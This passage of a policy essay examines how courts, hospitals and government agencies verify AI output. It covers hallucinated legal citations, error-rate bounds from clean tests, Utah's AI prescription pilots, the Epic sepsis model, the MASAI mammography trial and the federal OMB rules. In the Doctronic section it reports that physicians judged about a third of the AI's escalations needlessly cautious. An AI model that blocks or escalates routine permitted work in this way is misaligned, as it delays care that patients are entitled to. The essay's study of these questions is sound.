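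In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case that Williams uses as an example, a lawyer filed hallucinated material despite the law firm's written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and task required. That seems a weak explanation for invented citations, since any attempt to look them up would have helped. A simpler explanation is that the lawyer didn't follow the policy.

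The argument is more convincing for the approval of tools. When the New York court system's technology division approves an AI product, it vouches only for the product's technical safety. Judges and court staff could easily assume that the approval also covers how well the product does particular legal tasks. The state bar association's ethics guidelines have a similar gap. They tell lawyers to vet tools for reliability, although the association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

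Under Opinion 512, lawyers can fill this gap with their own tests, but a small test is poor evidence of a low error rate. If a lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Checking 300 without finding a mistake would lower that limit to about 1%. Few small firms could do this for every tool and task, and they would have to start again when the model changed. Courts or bar associations could run such tests once and publish the results, which would be much more efficient.

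Lawyers already have good evidence of this kind for one task, finding relevant documents in large lawsuits. Each side may have to search millions of documents, and software has helped to sort them for over a decade. People label a sample by hand, and the parties can then estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. Courts accept the method because of these measurements. Williams points out that this software was easier to test than a drafting tool because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. With a drafting tool, a single fabricated case in a brief is a failure even if the other 99% of the citations are genuine.

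### How much a citation check can catch

The obvious reply to Williams is that lawyers don't need to know an error rate if the check is cheap enough to do every time. Williams concedes that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate software. Suppose it costs $2 to confirm that a case exists, and an invented case does $5,000 of harm to the client, the opponent and the court. If looking up a case always exposes a fake, the check is worthwhile whenever more than one citation in 2,500 is invented. That threshold is so low that the narrowest part of New York's model rule, that a paper must contain no fictitious cases or statutes, is a reasonable demand even without evidence about error rates.

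The reply works less well for real cases that a brief describes wrongly, because looking up a case confirms only that it exists. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that a quick skim may not expose the error either, because the case may well concern a related area of law. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. Confirming that each case existed would have exposed the fabricated cases but not necessarily the other errors.

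Software also misses some citation errors. Williams reports that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested AI systems in 2026 on legal briefs with planted errors. The systems reliably found non-existent cases and mismatched names, but did not reliably find wrong page references or misrepresented content. The most sensitive one found 83% of the errors, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

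Someone therefore has to read the cases, which costs far more. Suppose a lawyer charging $300 an hour spends 15 minutes on each case and catches 60% of the misdescriptions. If an uncaught misdescription also does $5,000 of harm, reading is worthwhile only when more than 2.5% of the citations are misdescribed. Here the error rate does matter, and Williams is right that lawyers seldom know it. In California they have to read the authorities anyway. The rule is clear, but if AI tools became very reliable, it would require a lot of reading that finds no errors.

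Fines alone give lawyers little reason to do this slower work. The median amount in the US entries that record one was $3,000, Vaquill found. Reading 30 cases at $75 each costs $2,250. A lawyer who cared only about a $3,000 penalty would read them only if skipping the work carried more than a 75% chance of having to pay. Courts have other sanctions that matter more to most lawyers, including suspension, and they can make the consequences much more expensive:

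- In Oregon, a judge ordered two lawyers to pay $110,000 in fines and attorney fees, though he called the case a "notorious outlier", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.
- In New York, a judge issued case-ending sanctions after a lawyer repeatedly filed false citations, as National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) describes.
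- In California, a federal court allowed a party to file its motion again without the hallucinated cases but barred it from replacing them with new authority or argument. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, reports that the opponent also recovered attorney fees for dealing with the errors.

The last two examples also show a problem with severe sanctions. The client may lose the case, or some of its best arguments, because the lawyer failed to do a check that only the lawyer could have done.

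### Omitted authorities

Reading every case cited in a brief doesn't reveal which relevant cases are missing. Williams considers such omissions undetectable without redoing the work. A New York judge has said that AI-generated filings that omit controlling decisions of the state's appeal courts are a major concern.

Lawyers can find some omitted cases without repeating all the research. Legal databases list the later decisions that cite a given case, so a lawyer who looks up the cases cited in a brief may find an important decision that the AI missed. The method fails if the missing case belongs to a line of authority that the brief doesn't cite.

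Lawyers also have opponents, a safeguard that most users of AI lack. An opponent has a strong incentive to look for invented cases and to cite any unfavourable decision that a brief left out, whereas nobody is paid to find mistakes in a benefits office's letters. But if the AI overlooks a decision that would have helped the client, the opponent has no reason to mention it. The client may then lose without anyone finding out why, and the case will not appear in Charlotin's database.

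### People without lawyers

People representing themselves account for 59% of the US entries that Vaquill counted. The British share is similar. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026), a barrister, classifies 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these figures describe his collection and don't establish which group makes more errors. Establishing that would require knowing how many people in each group use AI.

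New York's model rule applies to "every attorney or party", so a tenant fighting an eviction has to understand an AI tool's limitations, review the court paper and certify the result, just as a law firm does. The tenant may have no other help. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans receive no help or too little for 92% of their civil legal problems. A strict ban on AI, or a duty heavy enough to have the same effect, would leave many of them without any help.

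Part of the duty is easier for non-lawyers to meet than Williams suggests. Anyone with an internet connection can look up many cases in a free database such as CourtListener and see whether a case is missing, although a genuine case may be missing too. But deciding whether a real case supports an argument, or whether the AI has missed a better one, requires legal knowledge that they lack.

New York judges seem to take this into account. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 cases in a year in which the state's judges sanctioned or warned people over false material. Six involved people without lawyers, and judges were not fining them heavily. A Maine court was harsher in 2023, when it dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint over fabricated case law and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's fees and costs.

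Lenient fines don't repair the damage to the litigant's case, because an argument built on an invented precedent fails even if the judge is sympathetic. A court could do more by looking up the citations itself when someone submits a paper electronically, and returning a list of those it can't find so that the litigant can correct the paper before a judge or opponent sees it. The court would have to treat the list as a warning rather than a finding, because a mistyped page number can make a real case look fake, and a litigant without a lawyer might then delete a good authority.

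## Testing a system before use in health care

Doctors would save very little time if they checked every AI-written prescription as closely as lawyers must check court filings. A hospital or regulator can instead test the system on a limited number of cases and, if it does well, check later outputs less closely.

### How much a clean test can show

If reviewers check 100 prescriptions written by an AI system and find no errors, the system may still make errors. One that gets 1 prescription in 200 wrong will write 100 correct ones in a row about 61% of the time.

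Statisticians therefore calculate how high the error rate could be without making a clean test very surprising. If the error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system makes no errors in n test cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 cases without an error, the upper limit is about 3%. Showing that a system makes fewer than 1 error in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

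This calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share q of them, the limit rises to 3/(qn). The last column of the table uses the benefits office's catch rate of 60%.

| Cases with no errors found | Upper limit if reviewers catch every error | Upper limit if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |
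| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

Better reviewing can make up for a smaller test. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors learn as much from 1,000 clean cases as reviewers who catch 60% learn from 1,500. A hospital can't calculate the limit without knowing its reviewers' catch rate, which is another reason to plant known errors among the test cases.

The upper limit on the error rate for all patients together may be far too low for some groups. If 50 of 1,000 test patients have kidney disease and the system makes no errors, the limit is 0.3% overall but about 6% for the kidney patients. A system that was wrong for 1 in 20 kidney patients would make no errors in those 50 cases about 8% of the time.

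A test at one hospital may be a poor guide to how well a system will work at another, where patients are sicker or staff record symptoms differently. After a software update, a hospital can rerun the old test cases on the new version with fairly little work, because it already knows the right answers, but this won't reveal errors on kinds of patients the old cases left out.

### Utah's acne pilot

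In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI system to issue first-time prescriptions for acne. As ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the process, adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The pilot is a staged release:

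| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100, over at least four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | Up to 500, over at least eight weeks | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

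To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the system must not have missed any "hard stops", which are rules that block a prescription or send the patient to a physician, such as when the patient is pregnant or has severe acne.

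If the reviewers found no errors in the first 100 patients, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3% if they catch every error, or 5% if they catch only 60%. The second physician may lower the 5% figure. Two physicians who each catch 60% of errors, and whose mistakes are independent, together catch 84%, which gives a limit of 3.6%. If they overlook the same errors, the limit stays at 5%. After 500 patients with no errors found, the limit would be 0.6% if the reviewers catch every error and 1% if they catch 60%.

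But Nolla could have five disagreements in 100 cases and still meet the 95% target for advancing, even though the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 10%. The state's FAQ describes agreement sustained "across hundreds of cases", which would be a stricter test than 100 patients with one case each. Some disagreements will be matters of preference, such as which of two suitable creams to try first, so the company and the state need to record how serious each one is.

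The requirement for no serious adverse events is easier to meet than it sounds, because an event that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not occurring among 500 patients.

Missed hard stops are also hard to detect in a small pilot, because only patients who should trigger one can reveal a miss. If 10 of the first 100 patients should have been blocked and the system blocked them all, it could still be missing up to about 26% of such patients. Nolla can run thousands of invented cases through the rules without waiting for pregnant patients to arrive, and the state says independent auditors will stress-test the rules. These tests would show whether the system blocks a patient who reports a pregnancy, but not how often patients fail to report one.

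Monthly sampling in stage 3 would be slow to detect that the system had become worse. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update raises its error rate to 2%. A physician who reads 100 of them and catches 60% of errors would have about a 30% chance of finding no errors in the first month, during which about 20 patients would receive a wrong prescription. The review of side effects would find some of these errors, but probably not a prescription for a cream that didn't work.

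A staged release can also be reversed. Under the state's rules, a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach returns the system to full physician review. The FAQ doesn't list a model update as a trigger. It would be sensible to also require full review of the first few hundred prescriptions after each major update, since the earlier clean cases came from a different version.

Despite these gaps, the plan seems reasonable for acne. The AI may prescribe only certain creams and other topical treatments, so most mistakes will do little harm and patients can stop using the product. The state says it requires more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is consistent with the cost formula. An upper limit of 1% may be good enough for an acne cream but far too high for a drug that prevents strokes.

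### Results from Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

Utah's earlier pilot does include drugs that prevent strokes. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has processed requests to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). These include the blood thinner apixaban but no controlled substances.

Under the original agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), physicians would review all the AI's prescription renewal decisions for the first 250 patients before they reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review the decisions after they reached a pharmacy, and from then on they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement listed measures of success, such as how often the system's decisions matched physicians' decisions, but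 set no minimum score.

Doctronic's proposal for the pilot cited a study, co-written by the company's two founders, that tested its AI on 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The results are encouraging for urgent care, but renewing a prescription is a different task. A patient asking for another 90 days of blood pressure tablets may feel well and still need a blood test first.

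In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the board argued that a renewal requires clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were reviewing every recommendation in the first phase. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board's concern applies most strongly to the later phases, when the AI's decision takes effect before a physician sees it.

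In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

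The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Suppose a second physician had reviewed every recommended renewal and had also objected to 9%. Both physicians objected to 3%, so at least one would have objected to 9 + 9 − 3 = 15%, and both would have approved only 85%. The same AI could therefore score 97%, 91% or 85%, and only the first score would pass a 95% test. Utah should specify which count it will use before a company reports its results.

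The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a fall or a new medicine, the physician might have had no way to know. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether to require access to the patient's health record, which would let reviewers find some of these omissions.

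The disagreements don't seem to have involved obvious dangers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disputed cases it reported from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". A third-party test found weaknesses that could be exploited through deliberate misuse, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

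Physicians thought 31% of the AI's escalations, or about 9% of all cases, were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients waiting for a routine renewal, but it would also change the system that physicians had tested. If the AI approved all the cases it had been too cautious about, about one in nine of its approvals would be of a kind it had no record of approving. The state says it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, warned more generally that vendors may change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it received at first.

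The state has since made the first phase stricter. Originally, the whole system could advance after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. The drug list has at least eight classes. If 250 prescriptions were spread evenly across eight groups, each would have about 31, and finding no errors would only rule out error rates above about 9% in each group. With 250 in each group, that threshold falls to 1.2%, or 2% if reviews catch only 60% of errors. Even this would be weak evidence for letting an AI renew blood thinners without prior review.

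Some of those prescriptions may not be independent cases. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If the AI misunderstands a patient's medical history, it may make the same mistake on each of them, so the state should count patients as well as prescriptions.

The stricter rule will also take longer to satisfy. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes data that local journalists obtained from the state on 2,317 renewal requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. That share is hard to compare with the 72% approval rate, because the 2,317 may include requests from people who gave up or failed the identity check. If only completed renewals count, eight groups would need 2,000, which would take at least two and a half years at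 that pace. The state can extend a pilot to three years in total. Uncommon drugs might never reach 250, in which case physicians would have to keep reviewing those renewals.

Every prescription carries a physician's name, even in the later phases, when that physician may never have seen it. The state says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the original Doctronic agreement, in which the state promised not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against physicians who serve only as the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and Nolla's agreement (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. The American College of Physicians (2026) has urged the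 licensing board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have sometimes widely adopted a prediction tool before anyone outside its developer published a large test of it. Epic Systems, a major supplier of electronic health records, built a model to predict which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

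They examined 38,455 hospital stays, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the results were:

| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, was 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

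Many of the correct alerts were of little use because clinicians had already begun treatment, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts.

Epic had developed the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Chance was therefore a very small source of uncertainty, and a larger sample would not have solved the problem. The more important question was whether those encounters resembled the ones at other hospitals. A hospital can learn far more about how a model will perform on its patients from a local test on a few thousand of them than from a huge test somewhere else.

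Such a test need not delay anyone's treatment. The hospital can run the model on old records, as the Michigan team did, or let it score current patients without showing the scores to staff. It can then compare the scores with the patients' outcomes before deciding whether to switch on the alerts.

Many hospitals report evaluating predictive models locally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy with their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a federal analysis of the 2024 survey, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models and about four in five of those evaluated accuracy.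 The two analyses may count evaluations differently, so the increase in accuracy evaluation could be smaller than it looks.

These surveys are weak evidence about the quality of the tests. A hospital that briefly looked at 50 scores and one that repeated the Michigan study could both say they had evaluated accuracy. The surveys also concern predictive models, so the results may not apply to newer systems that write notes or suggest diagnoses. It would be more useful to ask how many cases a hospital tested, what it compared the outputs with, and whether it finished testing before staff began to rely on the system.

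### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could reduce human checking in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. The radiologists could see the AI's scores and the suspicious areas it had marked.

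Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening, in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. Gommers and colleagues (2026) added the two-year follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

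| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with a similar rate of false alarms (1.5% against 1.4%). Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, matter most for deciding whether the reduced checking was safe. Readers missed some that were visible on the earlier mammogram, so a rise in interval cancers would have suggested that the second radiologist had been catching cancers that the AI and one radiologist did not.

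There were 12% fewer interval cancers per woman with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, so it passed narrowly. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and it can't yet show whether fewer women die. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused harm.

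The trial tests reduced checking much better than a measure of agreement with doctors would. If an AI and a radiologist overlook the same tumour, they agree, but the tumour may still appear as an interval cancer. The Utah pilots have no equivalent comparison. If Doctronic's AI and a reviewing physician both overlook a drug interaction, the case counts as a success unless the patient is harmed and someone reports it.

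Utah could randomly assign patients to the AI or to ordinary renewal and compare how many miss doses, need urgent care or suffer side effects. A pilot of a few thousand people could detect changes in common outcomes such as missed doses, but it would be too small for rare harms, since even the 106,000 women in MASAI had only 175 interval cancers.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so its results don't directly support letting AI clear mammograms alone. The trial tested one company's system in one country's screening programme, so a hospital with different equipment or less experienced radiologists would still need to test the system locally.

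### The US exemption for advice that clinicians can review

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
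- It gives health professionals recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it.

The last condition substitutes a clinician's check of the output for the regulator's test of the system. If software meets all four conditions, its developer can sell it without first showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how accurate it is.

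The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the conditions. It recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, its inputs, the logic behind its advice, the data used to develop it and any validation results, in language the intended user can understand. The software should also indicate when relevant patient information is missing. Software for urgent decisions generally doesn't qualify, because the clinician may not have time to review the basis for its advice. The revised guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

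These conditions exclude several of the systems described above. The Swedish AI analyses images, and a sepsis alarm usually calls for an urgent response. Nolla's system analyses face scans and gives its results to patients, so it would probably fail two of the conditions. Utah's agreements change only how state rules apply, and the FDA keeps its authority over medical software.

An AI system that answers a doctor's questions and cites guidelines seems more likely to qualify. But the exemption depends on whether a clinician *can* review the basis for the advice, which is much easier to show than that clinicians catch its errors. The physicians who used CORA had the relevant passages in front of them and still abandoned many correct answers. A developer could plant errors, measure how often clinicians catch them, and publish the result alongside the accuracy figures. Without such a test, no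 one may know how well the review works until a hospital has bought the software.

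## Rules and practice in government agencies

Governments usually want their agencies to adopt AI quickly and to check it carefully. In the United States, both demands come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21), which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to federal agencies in April 2025. The memorandum directs agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". It also requires them to test some AI systems before deploying them and to stop using any that don't comply.

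### High-impact AI under M-25-21

The safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including deciding who gets a benefit, detecting fraud against government programmes, hiring federal employees and allocating care under public insurance. If the benefits office were a federal agency, its letter-drafting system would probably fall into the category of deciding who gets a benefit.

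Agencies have to follow seven practices for high-impact AI:

| Practice | When |
|---|---|
| Test the system in a way that reflects real-world outcomes | Before deployment |
| Assess its expected benefits, data, costs and possible harms | Before deployment, with later updates |
| Train and assess the staff who act on its output | Periodically |
| Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe | During use |
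| Monitor its performance and any harmful effects | During use |
| Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | After a decision |
| Collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate | During design and use |

OMB requires an agency to verify the system as a whole before relying on it, and to produce the evidence. If the vendor keeps its model secret, the agency must still test the system, either by querying it and observing the outputs or by giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results.

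The standard of evidence is much less clear. OMB sets no maximum error rate, so an agency could find that 5% of the letters a system writes are wrong and deploy it anyway, if an official signs to accept the risk. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, but that person works for the same agency. Agencies must assess the staff who use the system, but they don't have to measure what share of its errors those staff catch.

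An agency can also lawfully avoid some or all of the practices by obtaining a waiver, running the system as a pilot, or deciding that a use presumed to be high-impact is not.

To waive a required practice, an agency's chief AI officer must conclude in writing that the practice would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify it again every year. Deciding that a use isn't high-impact takes less work, since an official only has to document the reasons and notify the chief AI officer. The agency is supposed to publish a summary of either decision with its justification, but officials still have a good reason to reclassify a system instead of requesting a waiver.

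A pilot is exempt from the seven practices if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and people can opt out where possible. The agency must still apply the practices "where practicable". Some exemption is sensible, because an agency can't learn how a system performs in daily work without trying it there. But OMB doesn't define "limited", so a pilot can last a long time.

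### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or safely stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports what happened when the outlet, which covers federal technology, contacted 28 agencies. Their answers and published inventories of AI uses varied widely:

| Agency | Result |
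|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, and had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not completed |
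| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Did not reply and had not published updated inventories |

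The deadline clearly had some effect, since several agencies withdrew systems. It is harder to tell how well they tested the rest, because a completed inventory field shows only that someone described a test. Some of the reclassifications also look reasonable. An office assistant such as Copilot mostly drafts emails and summarises meetings, and few of those outputs decide anyone's rights. However, staff can also use it to write a paragraph that does decide someone's rights.

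FedScoop found hardly any waivers. It described only one, at the Energy Department, for a document search tool that the department had already classified as not high-impact.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its update in late July, almost four months after the deadline. Its January inventory had already relied heavily on decisions that presumed high-impact uses were not high-impact, FedScoop reported. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the new version filled in most of the missing safeguards but made some odd changes:

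- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously described.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tool back to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".
- ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

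DHS also made one change in the other direction. It raised a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, which shows that reclassification can work as OMB intended. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, still judge that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

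Two audits in September 2026 looked more closely at the evidence behind such entries. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Treasury's tax inspector general found documents describing the testing for only one of five AI uses, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). IRS managers replied that staff had checked the data for these systems but had not made written procedures a priority. They may well be right, but without a record nobody can tell whether a test went well or never took place, or repeat it after the system changes. The IRS also promised impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems as of November, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to stop using systems that didn't comply.

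The second audit concerned the Small Business Administration (SBA), which had reported no high-impact uses. In April the SBA told the GAO, Congress's audit office, that it had paused its use of AI except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. It also had a $300,000 contract, dating from January, with the software company Palantir to find fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA's inspector general considered this a high-impact use, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general seems to have the better argument, because detecting fraudulent use of government services is on OMB's list. The project was also missing from the inventory, although SBA (2026) had announced in July that it was formalising the pilot and using the software to help investigate and prosecute fraud.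 The SBA later accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

### Human review as a reason not to test

Many of these disputes are about the phrase "a principal basis". If an official reads the AI's output before deciding, an agency can argue that the decision rests on the official's judgment and that the AI is therefore not high-impact.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring policy, concluded in an August 2026 memo that AI used to evaluate job applicants usually isn't high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). OPM argued that when an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review supplies the justification for the decision. It added that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a system. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology,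 a digital rights group, objected that an AI summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job and still escape the safeguards.

OPM's reasoning would be sound if officials reviewed applications independently, but the exemption removes the requirement for a test that might show whether they do. Even physicians who had answered first often deferred to CORA when it was wrong, and an official who starts with an AI's ranking of the applicants is less independent than they were. OMB's text also counts against OPM's reasoning, because it allows a use to be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

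An agency could run a small experiment to test whether AI recommendations are a principal basis for its decisions. Suppose the benefits office takes 200 old claims of similar strength and shows caseworkers an AI recommendation to approve for a randomly chosen half and to refuse for the rest. If caseworkers approve 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, the recommendation is plainly a principal basis for many of their decisions. If they approve 90% and 88%, OPM's argument is much stronger, although with 100 claims in each group the true difference could still be as large as about 11 percentage points. At 15 minutes a claim, the experiment would take 50 hours of staff time.

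OPM and Anex-Ries both point out that agencies can still use AI tools classified as high-impact. An agency that disputes the classification and loses has to test the tool, which it would often need to do anyway to know whether the tool is any good.

### Rules in the UK, Australia and the European Union

The UK relies more on guidance. The government's AI Playbook calls for meaningful human control at the right stages, and a separate transparency standard requires central government to publish records of the algorithmic tools it uses in decision-making. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, advises public bodies to start with small, low-risk pilots and use evidence to decide whether to stop, redesign or expand them. Its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) suggests questions for the committees that oversee risk, such as how managers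 measure success and whether they have planned and paid for rigorous testing.

The NAO also warns about pilots "drifting into live use without proper controls", which is a fair description of the danger at the SBA. But it recognises that caution has drawbacks too. It expects some pilots to fail, and calls it a major flaw to judge experiments by the same value-for-money tests as established technology. Its questions are good, but an organisation with a weak answer can still go ahead.

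Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, revised in December 2025, is closer to the American model. For each AI use the policy covers, agencies must name an accountable person and assess the likely impact.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these four that puts much of the burden of proof on developers. Before selling a "high-risk" system, the developer must show that it meets the Act's requirements, often through its own internal assessment. This category includes many tools for deciding on public benefits. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The public body using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before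 first using it.

Article 14 comes closer than the American memorandum to requiring oversight that works. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and a developer can design a good override button without showing that caseworkers will press it at the right time. The Act is strictest about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

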